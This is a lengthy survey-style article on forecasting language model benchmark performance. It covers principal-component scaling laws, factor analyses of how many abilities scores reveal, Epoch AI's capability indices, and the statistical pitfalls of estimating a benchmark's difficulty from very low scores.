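The gain from chain-of-thought grew from about 10 percentage points at the lower level to 44 at the higher, while the gain from self-consistency grew from 1 point to 5. The held-out models broadly followed these curves, and predictions from compute or model size were less reliable. Fitting only 12 well-chosen models out of the 47 gave almost the same curves, but random selections did much worse.

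Compute was a better baseline on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It gave reasonable predictions both with and without chain-of-thought, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise. It still mispredicted the Phi models, which the components predicted well.

### The predictions registered in advance

A held-out test can overstate a method's accuracy if its designers saw the held-out results while choosing the details. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B.

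On the four emergent tasks, the formulas extrapolated accurately to the new models. On GSM8K, the predictions were reasonable for both chain-of-thought methods but, in the researchers' words, "a bit off" for prompts without reasoning. The components still predicted performance better than training compute did in all three cases. The update did not report new results for the agent formulas, which were based on the fewest models.

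Ruan and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks from a new version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard. They had to fit new curves, so this was another held-out test, not a check of registered predictions. The forecasts were again reasonable and better than those from compute.

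This is good evidence that the original curves were not just overfitted to 77 models. But it covers only four months, and all 20 models predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which produce long chains of thought before answering.

### Predicting a model before it exists

A developer deciding whether to train a large model has no benchmark scores for it, so the original method can't help. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, replaced the observed components with skills that they estimate from a model's size and training data:

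skill = family constant + b₁ log(parameters) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(parameters) × log(tokens).

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The family constant represents efficiency. All families share the other coefficients, so one small model is enough to estimate a family's constant and predict how its larger members perform.

Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and 30 families. For each test family, they included only the smallest model in the fit and predicted the rest. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a curve based on compute and an adaptation of the component method. It also matched or beat a version that treated every benchmark separately, which suggests that the benchmarks share information about a few skills.

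They then predicted results on tasks outside the main table. After leaving out Llama 3 70B, they estimated its skills from its size and data and predicted its HumanEval score with what they call "decent accuracy". For AgentBench, they had to drop the family constants to avoid overfitting. They also predicted how often three held-out models would solve MATH problems if allowed repeated attempts, using question-level curves fitted to seven other models. A model that solves a question with probability p on one attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it at least once in k independent attempts. The predicted gains from repeated attempts were close to the real ones.

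The most accurate version of Sloth also learns the shape of the curve relating skill to score instead of assuming it is logistic. Polo and colleagues warn that the learned curve fits existing models well but is not guaranteed to fit a model very different from them.

### Components compared with other predictors

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct comparison in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, sorted them into four groups by release date, and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it. One predictor was the first principal component of the scores on the other benchmarks. Another was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers.

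The typical error (root mean squared error) was 6.8 percentage points when predicting from the component, 8.0 from Elo, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. So a model's other scores predicted the missing one better than its compute did, even with only one component instead of three.

This comparison assumed that the new model's component was already known. For a true forecast, Pimpale and colleagues had to predict it first. They fitted a straight line from release date or compute to the component or Elo rating of the leading models, and then a logistic curve from there to the benchmark score. They also tried going straight from date or compute to the score. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, for leading models only:

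| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The component gave the best results from either starting point, but the differences are uncertain because few models were at the frontier and some test windows lasted only two months.

For agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo because many leading models lacked the scores needed to compute a component. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified and models in a simple, untuned setup would solve 54%. They cautioned that reasoning models might make the forecasts too low. Because these forecasts don't use components, they are a less informative test of observational scaling laws than the comparison of predictors.

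Kearns improved on the components with a model that explicitly estimates the effect of a language model's size and allows for measurement error in the scores. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

### Later models and changing training methods

The relation between compute and scores has shifted since 2024, at least in mathematics. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and checked them against models from the next.

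On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, too many newer models exceeded the boundary. A related fit using model size and date put the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on those problems at 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the boundary rose from 15% to 52%.

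Zhang and colleagues also computed principal components and found that only the first rose clearly with compute. Better training had evidently changed how capable a model could be for a given amount of compute. A method that starts from a model's own scores has an advantage, because those scores already reflect the better training. But the relationship between the simple benchmarks and the harder task could also change.

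Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested that possibility on much newer models. Their table of public scores includes recent reasoning models and many benchmarks for mathematics, coding and agents. The table has too many gaps for Ruan and colleagues' method, so they used their own method to fill in the missing scores. For each of 27 newly released models, they fitted the table as it stood before the release, added five of the model's own scores and predicted the others.

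The median error was 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than when scores were hidden at random. That is close to the smallest error such data allow, since repeated runs can shift a score by 1 to 3 points and different testing software can shift it by more than 5. So scores remained predictable from one another after reasoning models arrived, though every benchmark in the table already had scores from at least eight models.

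### Tasks that weaker models cannot do

All these methods need examples of success on the task they predict. Ruan and colleagues could forecast steep improvements because some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance. Of the harder leaderboard benchmarks, they kept only those on which some existing models had "non-trivial" scores, which ruled out IFEval and MUSR. They set the compute cutoff for GPQA and MATH two and three times as high as for BIG-Bench Hard, so that the fit would include more models with some success. On the Persian questions, where few of the fitted models beat chance, the confidence intervals could be wide.

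van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show what can happen without such examples. They fitted a logistic curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and used it to predict the score of the 32-billion-parameter version. The curve gave nearly 100%, but the real score was 12%. This was a fit to model size and not to components, but scores near zero would leave a curve based on components just as uncertain.

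Their remedy is to make the questions easier by a controlled amount. In one version, the prompt includes the first 10%, 20% or more of a worked solution. Even small models then solve some problems, and van Adrichem and colleagues fit one curve to all the results:

score ≈ σ(β₁ × model scale + β₂ × hint level + β₃).

The full formula also has a floor and a ceiling. The hinted results show how quickly scores rise with scale, and setting the hint level to zero gives a prediction for the original test. Using hints reduced the prediction error for Qwen2.5 from 88 percentage points to 3, and the median error across several model families and three benchmarks from 21 points to 4.3.

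The method works only if the small models can use the hints. In one family, many of the smaller models solved at most 12% of GSM8K problems even when given the whole solution. For these models, forecasts improved when a second model, which had seen the solution, influenced each word of the answer. Both approaches require an existing correct solution with readable reasoning, which is possible for a hard exam that human experts can answer but not for an unsolved research problem. The main results also exclude cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they test whether a forecaster can predict the size of a success that did occur.

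*Agent psychometrics* (2026) tries to come closer to predicting results on a completely new benchmark. It describes coding tasks and agents by their features, fits a model to results from three benchmarks, and predicts which tasks agents will solve on a fourth, without using any results from that benchmark. The predictions beat the baseline but were far less accurate than those of an ideal reference predictor, and the agents in the test could already solve some of the tasks.

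## How many abilities the scores reveal

A formula with one capability per model implies that, apart from noise, every benchmark ranks models in the same order, whether it tests geometry or software repair. Observational scaling laws are less strict, since they allow three components. The ECI depends fully on the assumption that a single ability determines the scores, because otherwise a benchmark would not have a single difficulty.

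Different benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Epoch AI computed rank correlations for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73. The medians for pairs in the same subject category and pairs in different categories differed by only about 0.1. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason to use a single index.

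But the correlations depend heavily on which models are compared. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so two benchmarks will both rank models from 2025 above those from 2019 even if they measure different things. Suppose that a model's maths and coding abilities each consist of a shared trend over time plus a deviation specific to that model, and that the maths and coding deviations are unrelated. If the trend has a standard deviation of 10 points across the models and each set of deviations has a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between the two abilities is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Among models released within a few months of each other, the trend might have a standard deviation of only 2. The correlation is then 4/(4 + 25), or about 0.14, although the models are just as specialised as before. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

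### Early factor analyses

Psychologists study this kind of question with factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error.

The loadings are the weights. Kearns points out that principal component analysis has the same form without the error term. If a benchmark has a quirk, such as an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can put it in the error term, but principal component analysis has to put it in a component.

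The first studies, both from 2023, found different numbers of factors. Ilić found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation in scores. Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) that together explained 82% of the variation on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks. Their analysis covered only 29 models, and its fit fell short of the usual standards in social science. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the three factors were correlated, and abilities that tend to rise together can also appear as one general ability.

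In 2024, Ilić and Gignac sorted leaderboard tests into abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit to the scores of 591 language models. They ended up with a general factor, which explained 66% of the variation, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

### A second component that looks like Claude

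In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It filled each gap in the table with a weighted average of the scores from the five most similar models.

The first component captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it looks like general capability. The second component had a much more uneven set of weights:

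| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
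| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on the second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and strong agentic performance does raise a model's value on this component, though coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified are not among those with the largest weights. The second component is unrelated to the first by construction, so it describes strengths and weaknesses relative to a model's general level. The negative weights on mathematics therefore don't mean that Claude models had low mathematics scores in absolute terms.

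Epoch AI also compared the components with those of random tables of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second could be an accident, but this is less likely because it closely matches one developer's models and that developer's known priorities.

The size of the first component doesn't explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. One is that a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers improve each one separately. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

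The two explanations lead to different predictions about tasks that developers have not worked on. If there is one underlying ability, a model's index should predict its score on an unusual new benchmark. If developers have improved many abilities at once, the index may not predict that score. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for separate abilities. A direct test would need a benchmark of a skill absent from the training data, but outsiders don't know what those data contain.

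### Does the general factor just measure size?

Kearns offers a third explanation. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so researchers may mistake size for an ability if their analysis doesn't include it. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The link was weaker in Ilić and Gignac's study, where size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor.

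To separate size from ability, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are all multiple-choice and range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The dataset is large and nearly complete, but it comes from a single benchmark and includes no agentic tasks.

Kearns's structured capabilities model has two linked parts:

- **Capabilities:** each capability = w × ln(parameters) + a residual for that model.
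- **Scores:** each converted score = a weighted sum of the capabilities + an error specific to the subtask.

The first part resembles a scaling law, except that two models of the same size can differ in capability. The second part is ordinary factor analysis. To fit the S-shaped curve with a linear method, Kearns converts scores to log-odds adjusted for guessing, ln((score − c)/(1 − score)), where c is the score from random guessing. Kearns then shifts and rescales the result for each subtask.

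Kearns fitted four versions, with and without the conversion and with and without size. All had five factors. A common measure of misfit, the root mean square error of approximation, was as follows (values up to 0.10 are acceptable, and lower is better):

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Converted scores | 0.062 | 0.068 |

Converting the scores improved the fit, while adding size made it slightly worse by this measure. The versions with size did better on two other criteria, AIC and BIC, which balance the likelihood of the data against the number of estimated quantities. On converted scores, adding size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better) with only five more estimated quantities. Size therefore helps to account for the scores, but which version is best depends on the criterion.

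Kearns's main evidence for the size explanation is that a dominant factor disappeared. With raw scores and no size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, the version with converted scores and no size gave almost the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion alone removes the dominant factor, so its disappearance is weak evidence for the size explanation. Finding several factors of similar importance also doesn't rule out a general ability, because the factors in these fits can be correlated.

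Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between pairs of subtasks. When Kearns predicted each subtask's scores from the models' parameter counts alone and correlated what the predictions left over, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between subtasks but leaves much of it unexplained. A better measure of scale might explain more, since parameter count ignores the amount and quality of the training data.

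**Held-out predictions.** Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task that wasn't used to estimate them. Kearns held out each of the 19 subtasks in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to the held-out subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the top 20%. Kearns compared this method with two others, one using principal components, as observational scaling laws do, and one using only model size. The table gives each method's mean squared errors on converted scores. The last column excludes temporal sequences, the subtask on which all three methods had their largest errors.

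| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Kearns's structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of the difference in average error came from one subtask, temporal sequences. The difference is not statistically significant. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, and a paired test on the published errors gives about 0.18. The structured model may well be better, but 19 subtasks are too few to show it.

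The last row is more informative because it shows that both methods that used other scores beat size alone on every subtask. If the shared factor only stood in for size, a model's other scores could not have predicted its subtask scores so much better than its size did.

### Fitting four abilities at once

A fit from September 2026 extended the Bayesian version of the ECI from one ability to four. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. A model's expected score passes the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score when the weighted sum of its abilities exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. A fit of another formula, in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, did not converge.

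They named the four abilities after the benchmarks most closely tied to each:

- **Fluid intelligence:** abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities:** long tasks, including those of SWE-Bench Pro.
- **Legacy question answering:** older and mostly saturated benchmarks such as BoolQ.

The scores alone were not enough to identify these four abilities. Only 6% of the table was filled, with about six scores per test-taker, and very different sets of abilities can produce the same scores. For example, one could describe each model by its maths and coding abilities, or by the average of the two and the difference between them, and both descriptions would predict the same scores. Requiring the weights to be positive rules out some alternatives but leaves others.

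When the makers ran the fit several times without further assumptions, the runs split between two sets of axes. They first added a prior for the human test-takers, whose scores were also in the table, requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, but the runs still disagreed. The makers then added a second prior that made each new release in a model family likely to improve on the previous one, with a larger expected gain after a longer gap between releases. With both priors, all the runs agreed on the axes. The same priors were not enough for a version with three axes.

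Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis, while fitting the scores as well as the other six did. The strongest models' positions did not change.

In leave-one-out tests, which predict each score from all the others, the four-axis fit beat a one-axis fit by about 1,000 points, with an uncertainty of 33. It beat the four-axis version without the priors by only about 107, so most of the improvement came from the additional axes. This is the best evidence here that one ability is too few, but it is probably overstated because the table includes human scores. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single axis has to get one of these groups wrong. A table containing only language models would be easier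 to fit with one axis.

The fourth axis may reflect which models were tested rather than an ability. Developers stopped running many of the older question-answering tests around the middle of 2024, so the benchmarks that define the axis have scores only from older models.

### The choice of benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, shows how much the number of abilities found depends on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 fitted a statistical model with several abilities to the individual answers of 100 open language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it gave two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

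All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the reasoning dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. BIG-Bench Hard correlated at 0.94, although Kearns found several factors within that benchmark alone. The two results are compatible because a benchmark's subtasks can differ in ways that hardly matter when the table also contains jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers.

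The safety dimension appeared because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety collection. Ai2 acknowledges that another selection could give other dimensions. The models were all released by March 2025, so the two dimensions might not describe newer models. Even so, the fit predicted held-out answers correctly 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark.

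Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning because Ai2 scored a missing or refused answer as the desired result. With that scoring, WMDP would need a negative slope in a one-number index, because better models would get lower scores on it.

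### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which show how far apart two abilities can be in practice. For each index, it keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from that subject. A model needs scores on at least two of those benchmarks.

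GPT-6 Astra has a general index of 166, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Its mathematics index is 170 and its software index is 164. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general index, at 164, but a higher software index, at 167. Which model is ahead therefore depends on the work. (Newer models have since overtaken both: according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the two in the title now top the general index.)

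A mathematics index of 170 means that GPT-6 Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 170. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, the general index predicts a score of 40% for this model and the mathematics index predicts 50%. This difference of 10 percentage points is a noticeable error for a forecaster who has only the general index, but it is small compared with the progress between model generations.

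Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the strength in software across most generations of Claude models. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have mathematics indices within one point of their general indices. Developers can evidently change a model's profile, so a pattern among today's models may not hold for later ones.

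These indices can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering. Epoch AI scales each one with the same two anchor models as the general index, which makes them all rise at about the same overall pace. The scaling also prevents either anchor from looking better in one subject than in another. But the anchors were near opposite ends of the "Claudiness" component, on which the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest value and GPT-5 had the lowest. Models that resemble an anchor may therefore look less specialised than they are.

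The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could improve greatly at cybersecurity with little effect on its general index. For the cybersecurity index, Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fitted all the difficulties again.

### The case for one number

Ho and colleagues knew that a single number could not fully describe a model. They used one anyway because few people had tried to put benchmarks on a common scale, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would give useful results. The formula's close fit on well-covered benchmarks, with an average R² of 0.71 to 0.81, suggests that it does. A formula with four abilities might fit better, but it would need extra priors and give less stable results.

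The single capability number also predicts a measure from outside the table of scores. The research group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85. They could do the same with 18 individual benchmarks, for which the median R² was 0.62. Six of the 18 had a higher R² than the combined number, but each of those shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

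The wide range of models improves all these figures, for the same reason that it raises the correlations between benchmarks. An index can explain most of the difference between a 2023 model and a 2025 model and still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a given task. The errors in Ho and colleagues' fit also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers optimise for different things. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

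### What this means for difficulty

When models have different strengths, a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on which models have taken it. In an invented example, a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark each have a difficulty of 145 on their own subject's scale and a slope of 0.1. One developer's models have a mathematics ability of 140 and a coding ability of 150. A second developer's models have a mathematics ability of 150 and a coding ability of 140. A one-number index puts both developers' models at about 145.

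| Models in the table | Mathematics score | Coding score | Fitted mathematics difficulty | Fitted coding difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer only | 38% | 62% | 150 | 140 |
| Second developer only | 62% | 38% | 140 | 150 |
| Both equally | 50% on average | 50% on average | 145 | 145 |

Mathematics looks 10 points harder than coding when only the first developer's models are included, and 10 points easier when only the second developer's are, even though the benchmarks are the same. More scores from the same developer would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them, because the error comes from the mix of models.

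In the real data, the mathematics and software indices of GPT-6 Astra differ by six points. So if a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark differ in difficulty by only a few points, the mix of developers in the table could be the cause. A gap of 30 points is much harder to explain that way. Comparing two benchmarks in the same subject is also safer, since a model that is unusually good at one will often be unusually good at the other.

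## What low scores can and cannot say about a benchmark's difficulty

An unusual mix of developers can shift a benchmark's estimated difficulty by several points. The error can be much larger on a benchmark that every model mostly fails, even if all the models have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the best score is 4%, no model has scored near the 50% that defines the benchmark's difficulty, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

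### From 2% and 4% to 50%

Another way to write the logistic formula is score = e^x/(1 + e^x), where x = α(C − D). When the score is low, e^x is small and the denominator is close to 1, so

score ≈ e^(α(C − D)) = e^(−αD) × e^(αC).

At low scores, a logistic curve is approximately exponential in capability. An exponential curve has no midpoint, and its shape doesn't show where growth will slow. Low scores can be used to estimate the growth rate, α, and the current level, but estimating the 50% point also requires assuming that the curve bends as the logistic formula specifies.

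The log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D), plotted against capability C, form a straight line that crosses zero where C equals the benchmark's difficulty D. If a benchmark has only low scores, all its points lie far below zero, and the fit estimates D by extrapolating the line up to zero.

Suppose two models with known capabilities of 150 and 155 on the ECI scale score 2% and 4% on a new benchmark.

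- Their log-odds are −3.89 and −3.18.
- The line rises by 0.71 over five points of capability, so the slope is 0.143.
- It still has to rise by 3.18, which takes another 22 points.
- The estimated difficulty is therefore 155 + 22, or about 177.

The extension is more than four times as long as the distance between the two models, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the difficulty. The table shows the effect of changing only the stronger model's score.

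| Weaker model | Stronger model | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 0.083 | 197 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.143 | 177 |
| 2% | 5% | 0.189 | 171 |

If the score falls by one percentage point, the difficulty rises by 20 points, which is the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If it rises by one percentage point, the difficulty falls by about 7. Changes of this size have little effect in the middle of the curve. If the same two models scored 40% and 55%, the difficulty would be about 153, and changing the stronger model's score by one percentage point would move the difficulty by a quarter of a point.

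Errors of this size are common on small benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a private set of 48 research-level problems, where scores of 2% and 4% mean one and two problems solved. If the stronger model solved three, the estimated difficulty would fall from 177 to 167. If it solved only one, the line would be flat and never reach 50%. If the models' true chances of solving each problem were 1 in 48 and 2 in 48, the stronger model would fail to beat the weaker one by chance in about 39% of comparisons.

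Technical faults can affect a low score as much as luck does. Grok 4 scored 2% on this set, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Eight of its 48 attempts ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI sent those straight to scoring, where they usually got zero. One more correct answer among the eight would have doubled Grok 4's score.

The Bayesian version of the ECI assumes that scores near zero are less noisy than scores in the middle, but this doesn't make up for the flatness of the curve. Dividing the noise in a score by the steepness of the curve gives the uncertainty in capability:

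2σ_b / (α√(s(1 − s))),

where s is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. With a noise level of 0.1 and a slope of 0.143, the uncertainty is about 3 ECI points at a score of 50% and 10 points at a score of 2%.

### Other curves through the same scores

Testing more models, or testing each one many times, would reduce the effect of luck. But even perfectly accurate scores of 2% and 4% would not determine the benchmark's difficulty, because the estimate also depends on the link function, the curve assumed to relate capability to score.

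A straight line through the two scores rises by 0.4 percentage points for each point of capability. At that rate, going from 4% to 50% takes another 115 points, which puts the difficulty at 270 instead of 177. At a capability of 177, the line predicts a score of only 13%.

Two other S-shaped curves, the cumulative normal and the Gompertz, give answers in between. Statisticians often use the cumulative normal in place of the logistic. The Gompertz levels off more slowly at the top. All four curves in the table pass exactly through 2% at a capability of 150 and 4% at 155.

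| Curve | Score at 160 | Score at 165 | Reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 8% | 15% | 177 |
| Cumulative normal | 7% | 13% | 184 |
| Gompertz | 7% | 11% | 194 |
| Straight line | 6% | 8% | 270 |

Even a new model at 160 would barely help to choose between them, because at that level they differ by at most about two percentage points, or one problem on a 48-problem test.

The straight line is the least plausible of the four over such a distance, since scores on older benchmarks generally followed an S-shape, but it is still a serious alternative within the observed range. Ho and colleagues also fitted a clipped line, which is straight between 0% and 100% and flat beyond. Its R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve, and its average error was slightly smaller, but the logistic curve had the better AIC. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two did similarly well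 in cross-validation, which tests a fit by predicting hidden scores from the rest.

Both curves had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The curves in the table differ by far less than that at the capability levels of models tested so far, so comparing overall fit can't show which curve is right for a new benchmark. It also can't test the upper half of a benchmark's curve when every observed score is near zero.

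The order of two hard benchmarks is also uncertain. Suppose the models score 2% and 4% on benchmark A, and 3% and 4.5% on benchmark B. Both models do better on B, so B is easier if the two benchmarks have the same slope. But scores rise more slowly on B, and logistic curves with separately estimated slopes put its difficulty at 191, compared with 177 for A. Forecasting which benchmark will reach 50% first therefore requires deciding how far to trust slopes estimated from a few solved problems.

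### Where the estimate comes from instead

When the scores say little about the slope, the estimate depends on other parts of the fit. If the slope were known, a single score would be enough to calculate the difficulty:

D = C + ln((1 − score)/score)/α.

For the model at 155 that scores 4%, the estimated difficulty is 195 with WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 170 with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The current ECI uses a prior that pulls poorly measured slopes towards those of other benchmarks. This is a reasonable guess if the new benchmark resembles the older ones, but it makes the difficulty estimate partly reflect how scores rose on the older ones.

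The original ECI fit relied on its L2 penalty. The penalty on difficulty tends to lower the difficulty estimate, while the penalty on slope tends to raise it by flattening the curve. A flatter curve through the same low scores reaches 50% at a higher capability.

In the example, raising the difficulty from 177 to 197 and lowering the slope from 0.143 to 0.083 increases the difficulty penalty by about 0.003 and reduces the slope penalty by about the same amount, after conversion to the original paper's scale. Missing the stronger model's score by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the squared error. Each penalty change is about 30 times as large, so the balance between the penalties can matter more than the scores.

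Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which also have the widest error bars. The example shows one way this could happen. A score one percentage point too low raises the estimated difficulty by 20 points, while a score one percentage point too high lowers it by only 7. If both errors are equally likely, on average they make the benchmark look harder than it is. The size of the bias in a real fit also depends on the penalties and on other models' scores.

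### Guessing and wrong answer keys

The plain logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing and errors in the answer key give many benchmarks a narrower range. A more general formula is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(α(C − D)).

The difficulty D is now the capability at which the score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. On a four-option test with a floor of 25% and no errors, the halfway score is 62.5%.

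Ignoring the guessing floor can make a hard benchmark look much harder than it is. Suppose models with capabilities of 150 and 155 score 27% and 29% on a four-option test. A plain logistic curve through these scores reaches 50% at 200. With a floor of 25%, the curve reaches 50% at 170 and its midpoint, 62.5%, at 175. Epoch AI avoids this error by subtracting the benefit of guessing before fitting the curve.

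The correction can't remove the effect of luck. On a four-option test with 198 questions, such as GPQA Diamond, random guessing produces scores with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so scores of 27% and 29% could both come from models that know none of the answers.

Wrong answer keys create the opposite problem at the top of the curve by limiting the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update corrected 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed another 7. If a model could not have received credit for any of those 19 problems, the maximum score on the old Tier 4 was 62%.

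Low scores would not have revealed this ceiling. A curve with a 62% ceiling and a curve without one, both fitted to scores of 2% and 4%, predict nearly the same score for a model with a capability of 160 (7.7% and 7.8%). They separate clearly only at higher capabilities. The curve with the ceiling reaches 50% at 183, while the other reaches it at 177. If the ceiling were below 50%, scores would never reach 50%, however capable the models became.

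Smaller corrections also matter when scores are low. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem. Regrading the old answers showed that five of the tested model versions had solved it, which was worth about two percentage points to each. In the earlier example, a change of that size moved the difficulty from 177 to 167.

### Easy and hard questions in one benchmark

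A single curve also hides differences between questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a collection of points on a scale of question difficulty. A model's score is the average of its chances of success at those points, so it depends on where the benchmark's designers happened to place the questions.

The study covered 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, coding and medicine. For most benchmarks, it ran 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters and estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, adding an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests. For the four agent benchmarks, it used results from an existing leaderboard. It then rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark so that the easiest question was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

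Few of the benchmarks covered this range evenly. On ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the range to be evenly spread. Eight had a gap of at least 10% of the range with no questions in it. Six of those eight had 50 questions or fewer, but HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, also had a gap of 17%.

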